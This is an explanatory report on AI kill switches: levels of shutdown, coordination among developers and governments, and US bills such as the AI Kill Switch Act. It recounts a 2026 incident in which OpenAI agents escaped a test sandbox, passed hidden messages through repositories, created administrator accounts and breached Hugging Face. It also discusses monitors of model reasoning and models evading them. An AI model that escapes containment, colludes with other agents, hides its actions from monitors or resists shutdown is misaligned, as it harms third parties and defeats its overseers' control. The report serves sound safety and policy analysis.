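# AI kill switches, decentralised AI and rivalry between states

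## What an AI kill switch is and where it can act

An AI kill switch is a technical mechanism, prepared in advance, for quickly stopping or restricting a running AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped its sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to halt them.

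It is much harder for several developers or governments to shut down their AI systems together than for one company to stop its own product. Copies of a model may run on machines that no single party controls. States that compete over AI, above all the United States and China, may also each hesitate to stop while their rivals continue.

### How a model runs

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a very large file of numbers. During training, thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust these numbers. Running the finished model is called inference. The chips use the weights to turn a request into an answer or an action. Most of these chips sit in data centres, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so stopping inference on one set of machines leaves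 the model intact.

Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own machines or those of cloud partners. Users send requests over a network, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A model's operator is whoever controls the machines it runs on, whether or not they built the model.

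Most of the recent alarm concerns agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explained in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an agent consists of a model and a harness. The harness is the program that calls the model and supplies its memory. Nguyen said it may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run on a computer in a different country from the model.

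### From the factory floor to software

In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji start with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. Industrial rules specify in detail what such a device must do. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) requires most machinery to have an emergency stop that ends the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risk. Releasing the stop may permit a restart but must not trigger one. Where machines work together, the stop must also shut down any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The emergency stop must back up other safeguards and may not replace them.

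A person usually has to press an emergency stop, but a safety instrumented system does the same job automatically. According to the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sensors and logic functions detect a dangerous condition, and final elements such as valves then bring the plant to a safe state. Good practice includes testing the system periodically for as long as it is in service.

AI doesn't always fit this pattern. A plant has a known safe state and a fence around it, but an agent may already have started processes in systems that belong to other people. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an opinion piece on business controls, points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. This is the "related equipment" problem from the machinery rules, but here the equipment may belong to a bank. Ending the agent's own processes may not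 be enough. The same piece reports August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

### The levels at which a switch can act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by intervention level, the layer at which someone can stop the system. Each level has one or more owners. An owner is whoever has technical control of the switch, and need not be the company that built the model. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. The table applies this scheme to six levels. The network examples and the contrast between one chip and a whole data centre come from Feldgoise and colleagues.

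| Level | Who holds the switch | Narrow use | Broad use | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account or agent | The business running the agent, or the provider of its software | End one session, or revoke one agent's credentials | Suspend a whole company's account | Legitimate work by the same agent or customer |
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud partner that hosts the model | Refuse API requests from one user or one harness | Close the model to everyone | Every product that depends on the model |
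| Network | Internet providers, cloud companies, the operator of a local network | Block one IP address | Cut the connections between many addresses | Other traffic to and from those addresses |
| Chip | The data-centre operator; with a built-in switch, perhaps the manufacturer or a government | Disconnect one chip | Disable a whole class of chips | Every job on those chips, including work unrelated to AI |
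| Data centre | The operator of the building | Isolate one group of servers | Close the site | The work of every customer on the site |
| Power supply | The site operator or the electricity company | Cut power to one group of servers | Cut power to the site | Everything without back-up power, possibly including neighbours |

Control is most precise at the account level. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. It also blocks the credentials that the agent needs. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* says the switch should sit outside both the harness and the model's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot override it. These controls depend on the business knowing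 which agents it has.

The main difficulty at the level of the model service is substitution. Nguyen pointed out that if OpenAI cuts off a harness, the harness can switch to Anthropic, then to another American provider, then to a Chinese model. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee a stop. That conclusion is too strong for many cases, because a harness of thirty lines of code can do very little without a model, and each commercial provider can refuse to serve it. But all the providers would have to refuse quickly, and a harness with its own copy of an open-weight model would not need any of them.

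Hardware is simpler to switch off, at least in a single building. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a local switch could be trivially easy, such as pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking internet access. But this also stops everything else in the building. Switches in the chips themselves could be more selective. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists them among possible data-centre controls, together with limits on interconnects, the links through which chips exchange data. Large models need many chips working closely together, so limiting these links can cripple a very large job without affecting small ones. However, a built-in switch may also give new parties control over the hardware. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objected to such proposals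 partly because users at home and abroad would fear that the US government could shut down their computing unilaterally.

The right level depends on the incident. For a criminal who misuses a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the IP address, the API access or the harness, or disconnecting the chips. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may call for several broader measures at once, which would require more coordination and cause more collateral damage. Whoever gives the order first needs to know where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

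### Five acts under one name

Journalists, lawyers and politicians use "kill switch" for at least five different acts:

- Stopping inference ends the running of a model on particular machines, along with whatever the model was doing there.
- Cutting users' access closes the service to some or all customers, while the model stays ready to run and the developer may go on using it.
- Halting training stops work on the next model and does nothing about existing ones.
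- Withdrawing weights means deleting the file or taking it off a download site. It works only on copies within the owner's reach.
- A promise not to build or release a model concerns future conduct and touches no running system.

In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to two of its Claude models, Mythos and Fable. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal guide for businesses, describes this as forcing Anthropic to turn the models off, but the order restricted who could use them. Taken literally, it would not have stopped a dangerous agent if the person using it was American.

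The term "kill switch" was used most loosely in May 2024, when 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Sloan's (2024) Fortune article on the agreement was headlined *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, but it describes a policy of halting development.

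*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; full text archived by AGORA) contains eight numbered commitments. The companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. None of the eight commitments requires a means of stopping a system that is already running. The fourth commits each company to set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and a company could choose to include a shutdown procedure there.

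Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner, read the pledge more broadly, welcoming it in the UK government release as a commitment to halt models that present extreme risks. He added that regulation would have to accompany it. Sloan pointed out the same day that the agreement had no legal force, defined no specific thresholds and did not bind competitors who had stayed away. So the Seoul text is a conditional promise not to build or release models. Its most interesting feature for a coordinated shutdown is that a Chinese company signed it.

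### What "distributed" can mean

People use "distributed" to describe several arrangements of AI systems that differ greatly in how hard they are to stop. A common objection to kill switches, that AI has no single plug to pull, does not distinguish between these arrangements. As the Indian Express (2026) reported the objection, AI systems run in data centres across the globe, and those data centres have robust back-ups.

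One company may own many sites. Although there is no single plug to pull, the company can shut down its service worldwide from the centre. Anthropic did roughly this in June 2026, when it disabled access to Mythos and Fable for everyone.

One service may also span several countries. A European company may run its application in Frankfurt but, as TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* notes, call a model hosted elsewhere and rely on identity and monitoring services in other jurisdictions. This hardly changes the engineering of a shutdown, but it does change the legal position, because German authorities could shut down the application in Frankfurt and leave the model running abroad.

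Many owners hold complete copies of an open-weight model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point spoke of AI on phones, laptops, physical networks and data centres, all of which someone would have to find before shutting it down. Mondaq observes that a switch on a privately owned device also needs some remote connection to the device and a user who has not tampered with it.

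Many owners can also split one model across their machines in a peer-to-peer network. Each machine holds part of the weights and passes its intermediate results to the next. No participant needs to hold the whole model, and there may be no company to which a government could send an order.

Here, "decentralised AI" means AI trained or run on machines with many independent owners. This includes scattered copies and split models, but not a single company's cloud, even if it spans many data centres and countries.

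### Five conditions for a coordinated shutdown

The first condition is that someone notices the danger in time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how safeguards might fail, ask whether people and institutions can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention still works. There is even less time to act when the person who notices has no access to the switch. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. That estimate comes from a campaign group, but CSET's question about how to contact the owner of a switch concerns the same delay.

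The technical means of cutting off access need some precision. Mondaq reports that Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest, so an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone. Whether an AI system would resist being stopped is a separate question. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

Someone must also have the authority to order a shutdown, and the owner of the switch must have a duty to obey. Who has that authority can be unclear even within one business. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer would shut down AI embedded in purchased software. A regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency might have to stop several companies at once, possibly under different laws. If authority isn't settled beforehand, the time gained by early notice is lost to legal argument.

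Coverage means that the order reaches every running copy of the system. Partial coverage still helps somewhat, because a copy left running on modest hardware can do less than the same model in a full data centre. But if an agent can copy itself, a single missed copy may replace the ones that were shut down.

Reciprocity means that rivals with comparable AI have to stop as well. When the British government rejected a kill-switch amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, it argued, according to TechRadar, that blocking models at home would not stop anyone from building or misusing them elsewhere. This argument is weaker against a switch for local emergencies, because a company that halts its own malfunctioning agent does not need its competitors to do anything. It is much stronger when the danger comes from a whole class of systems, or when a government expects a pause to cost its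 own economy while a rival moves ahead.

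## What developers can stop, alone and together

The developer of a closed model has more ways to stop it than anyone else, from closing a single account to disconnecting the hardware. In July 2026 OpenAI used most of these controls within ten days, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What one company can switch off

The narrowest stop applies to a single task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described how this would work for Astra, a model the company was about to release. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise suspicious activity, check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. For API customers, the task stops. OpenAI expects some false alarms to interrupt legitimate security work.

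Responders took broader measures in the July emergency. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had been using to pass messages. The same day, they blocked all runs of the evaluation, cut the test machines' outgoing network access and began rebuilding the compromised cluster, a group of servers that work as one. Over the following days they shut down the jobs that used the model family and moved its weights to restricted storage.

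Even within one company, it took nine days to find and shut down every copy, though OpenAI controlled the machines and nobody contested its authority. By 23 July staff had reported that all jobs involving the model family were down. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the main model and on models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, that was still handling a little traffic. The company is now developing tools to halt evaluations across all its systems by type of job, agent or test.

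These controls work only on the developer's own systems. By 20 July the agents had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and left files in an account on another company's storage service. Stopping the agents did not undo any of this. OpenAI had to arrange for the files to be removed, and Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials. The developer could not shut down a stolen copy of the weights either, so securing the weights matters as much as ending the jobs.

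### The Hugging Face incident as a test of notice in time

The agents left their sandbox while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

The best figures on the number of agents come from three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, two from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them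 joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, took an affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed |
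| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI started an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, informed Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the model family, including the last checkpoint it found |

On these dates, OpenAI fails the test of noticing in time. The attack was attributed nine days after it began and a week after it ended. The published evidence doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI stopped it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

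Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained it, and had notified law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had the power to stop the agents, but when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI's own research systems, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. Investigators made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

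OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the company's report as an admission that it had missed some signs and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert was one it failed to act on, since responders traced the activity to the right evaluation but let it run. The observation from late May was not fully used either, because the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered, a problem that more sensors would not have solved.

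Most of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues used data that OpenAI supplied, and they did not examine how the company detected the attack or responded to it. However, Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July is independent evidence, and the remaining dates are somewhat more credible because they do not make OpenAI look good.

### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's new alert procedure. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security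 and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This reverses the default of 27 June, as staff who are still unsure when the time runs out must now stop the run. But the two limits together allow about an hour. In OpenAI's chronology of 11 July, agents had shared working credentials with one another 26 minutes after the first leak of internal data from Hugging Face. Stopping the run after an hour would have come too late to prevent this, but well before the two days of deeper intrusion that followed.

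OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to its 26 August post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page. In early September it told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that people still make the shutdown decisions for now.

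OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face in July. The claim is plausible, because the company had similar monitors before the incident but did not run them on these evaluations. However, OpenAI has since used its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch the next incident, which OpenAI warns may look different.

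The monitoring also requires substantial extra computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of that used for the monitored inference. It depends partly on models writing down their reasoning in a form that monitors can use. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra does this less well than earlier models, although much of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring.

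Outsiders can check little of this. Rep. Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the logs of their recent security incidents. Neither released them, and he called both answers insufficient in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from his office. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented its own three incidents. Casar replied in a follow-up letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim without the logs.

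### Why a training pause is not an emergency stop

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted inference on its research clusters for every frontier-model run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure route fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume. This emergency stop ended processes that were already running, including harmless ones, because there was no time to separate them from the dangerous ones.

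The training pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August had a different purpose, which was to give the company time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. For two weeks it suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The incident was one reason for the slowdown, and another was Astra, a model that OpenAI had concluded on 7 August might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning roughly that it could break into well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

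A pause of this kind gives a company time to prepare for its next model, but it does not stop an agent that has already escaped. OpenAI's commercial models stayed in service throughout. A company can also plan a pause around its engineers' needs and resume when it is satisfied, whereas an emergency stop has to work without warning, often before anyone understands the cause of the emergency.

Anthropic's position shifted during the same month. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced its pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. On 31 August, however, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI's pause differed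 in scope, because it suspended a whole stage of training for its next products.

A leading developer will slow down without waiting for its main rival, at least for a few weeks, but it may not be willing to do so for long. An essay published by OpenAI promised that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but added that broader interventions were required.

### Could rival companies stop together?

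The argument for a joint stop starts from the similarity of the leading systems. If one company discovers that its agents can escape a test environment, its competitors' agents may be able to do the same. The company would warn the others, who would recognise the event as a trigger they had agreed on in advance. Staff who already knew whom to call would then halt the affected systems within hours. No company would gain by carrying on, and competition law would not prevent the joint stop.

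The first premise, a shared danger, has good support. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had agents act outside their limits in 2026, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their testing environments. Shared detection is harder. In July the decisive information came first from a public blog post and then from exchanges between two companies that did not at first know they were investigating the same event. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since an early warning to a competitor may later be used as evidence in a liability dispute.

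The companies' safety policies have no common trigger either. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Each sets out when its own company should tighten safeguards, and each treats hazards separately. None includes an explicit response to a case such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself. The paper also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold lay, even among those who preferred the cooperative outcome. AI companies may face the same problem, because they disagree about where the danger begins and cannot see how their rivals would respond.

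Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating membership draws up a library of scenarios and the harms that each could cause.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file "if-then" plans in a standard format. Each plan names the threshold for action, the action itself and the resources set aside for it.
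3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. Drills and real incidents provide lessons for updating the scenarios.

Suppose that, before July 2026, the library had included the scenario of an intrusion by an autonomous agent of unknown origin. Each developer would have filed a plan for responding to such news, perhaps by searching its own outgoing traffic at once and giving the victim a contact who could stop a run. OpenAI might then have found the connection on 16 July instead of 20 July. The attack would already have been over, but the agents would have had less time inside OpenAI's own systems, where they gained further access on 19 July.

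The registry would not switch anything off. Mengesha concedes that it could not guarantee compliance, that companies might file plans they had neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out, and that participants might mistake a filed plan for real preparation. The panel could choose the wrong scenarios or be swayed by the companies it was meant to prepare. Mengesha considers global coordination unrealistic while states distrust one another, and would start with national registries, bilateral arrangements or groups of developers. A minimal version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. That seems achievable, and it would help most with the two easiest parts of a joint stop, knowing whom to call and what they will do.

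It would help less with the temptation to carry on. A company that stops takes the whole loss, but shares the benefit with everyone. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, says that the share price of a Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the US government suspended two Anthropic models in June. Rivals plainly stood to gain, although the share price shows what investors expected rather than how many customers moved, and the letter was written to argue against sudden suspensions. It also says that the company that OpenAI's agents had breached needed a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too many of its requests. A joint stop by American developers could leave the victims of an attack in the same position.

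Mengesha would change these incentives by offering lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing in return for good plans. Companies would also post a bond or take out insurance, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own declared trigger was met. An authority would have to establish quickly whether the trigger was met, which OpenAI's own staff struggled to judge in June. A halt of a few hours gives competitors little to exploit, whereas a company that pauses for several months could lose its lead. Rivals are therefore more likely to keep to a joint emergency stop than to a joint pause in development.

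Competition law may also prevent developers from agreeing to pause training together. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly lists agreements that limit production or technical development among those it prohibits, and a joint pause comes close to that description. The article allows exceptions where the benefits meet certain conditions. A safety motive may not make a pause lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because price competition would endanger the public.

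Neither law prevents a company from deciding alone to stop its own model. Companies would face less legal risk if they shared only technical warnings about a specific incident and each then decided for itself, but they would lose the advance commitment that makes a joint stop reliable. A government order would avoid much of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act, still before Congress in early September, would allow the US government to issue such orders.

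## Government powers to order a shutdown

The US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules about when to use it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would replace this ad hoc approach with a written procedure.

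### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. The sponsors' copy of the text, dated 13 July, gives the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and critical infrastructure.

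The bill applies only to large systems and large companies. Training the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must offer the technology to third parties, for example through an API or a hosted service, and together with its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or shares a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. CISA would revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so these figures could change.

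Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to write rules requiring each company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down completely.

CISA would also have to consider the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure, and milder measures such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut down a system are due after 180 days, three months after the binding rules.

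The government could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident, provided that it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
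- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

An order would then go through these steps:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that an incident has occurred. Neither of them has a veto.
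2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the weights and operating records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has complied. CISA checks this by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
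5. The company has 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington.

The duty to verify the shutdown is one of the bill's better features, because a company's own confirmation may be wrong, as the first reports inside OpenAI were in July. The appeal procedure is weaker because the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no deadline for the court to rule. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last for weeks unless the judges suspended the order.

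Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would lose that amount in 25 days. A much larger company might be able to afford the fine, but the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

The bill does little to help the government notice an incident in time. A company would have 15 days to report one, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. The Secretary could act sooner only if they learned of the danger some other way.

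Some supporters also describe the order power more broadly than the bill's text does. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who praised it as a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. In the text, a credible risk triggers only the graduated measures that CISA must consider when it writes the rules, while an emergency order requires an incident to have occurred already. The difference is smaller than it might seem, because concealment and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody has been hurt.

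The bill's main limitation for a coordinated shutdown is that an order goes to "the covered entity at issue", the company whose system was involved in the incident. ControlAI wants regulators to be able to stop several companies at once. If CISA learned that four companies' agents shared the same dangerous flaw, the bill would let it act only against those that had already had an incident.

### Four test cases

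A commercial model hosted by its developer is the easiest case, because the developer controls the machines and can carry out every action on the list. A cloud company that offers the same model to its own customers could also receive an order if it earned enough from the model. The bill would not cover a new company whose first product was extremely capable, because the revenue test is based on the previous year. CISA could close that gap when it revised the definitions.

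The bill may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as limited to systems offered to third parties, which would exclude such a model. The text could also be read more broadly, because it defines a covered technology only by the cost of computing and requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology" of its own. A company that qualifies because of its commercial products might therefore have to keep a switch for its unreleased models too. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a laboratory that sells nothing, however powerful its models.

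The hardest case is an incident that begins in a test, as the breach of Hugging Face did. The bill sensibly excludes testing, because companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it and would do less of this if every alarming result could lead to a government order. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers has left that environment. A government lawyer could argue that the break-in happened outside the test. The company's lawyer would reply that the agent was still working on its test task, and that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could avoid having this dispute during an emergency by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

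Lieu's office nevertheless presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face incident. The bill fits the incident poorly, perhaps because the sponsors' copy is dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

A foreign company that publishes its weights for anyone to download might not meet the revenue test, and a download site may not count as a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". The Secretary could investigate abroad where the law allowed, but would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. Even a company that complied could not switch off copies on other people's machines. The bill would have more effect on a large American cloud company that sold access to the foreign model, because that company could receive an order if it met the revenue test. The government could therefore block the most convenient way to use the model,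 but private copies would keep running.

### Rival bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but would let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

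Paul's objection has less force against H.R. 9917, whose thresholds exclude almost every hospital and software company. But a prescription tool built on a large commercial model would still stop working if the government shut that model down. Kennedy's bill deals only with the technical means of shutdown, which OpenAI already had in June when its staff let the suspicious run continue.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, permanently prohibiting AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Advanced development would also have to pause until the department was fully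 staffed and had set its safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that developers could not train or modify the affected systems during the pause, or deploy unreleased ones. The bill would therefore cover models that no customer has used, which H.R. 9917 may not cover.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have proposed giving the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to examine an AI model before its release, with a possible extension of another 30. Under their American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Such a review might keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would not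 stop one that had escaped during development.

| Bill | Who decides | Systems affected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Over $100 million in training compute; at least $500 million in revenue | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Advanced models sold in the US | Fast-track request blocked on 16 September |
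| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | In the House bill, generally systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | In committee in both chambers |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, before release | Foundation models, as Commerce Department rules would define them | Introduced on 10 November; referred to two House committees |

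### Trump's position and the chances of a law

President Trump has accepted voluntary oversight and resisted binding rules. His executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers could give the government early access to their models. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, his Commerce Department imposed the restrictions on Anthropic.

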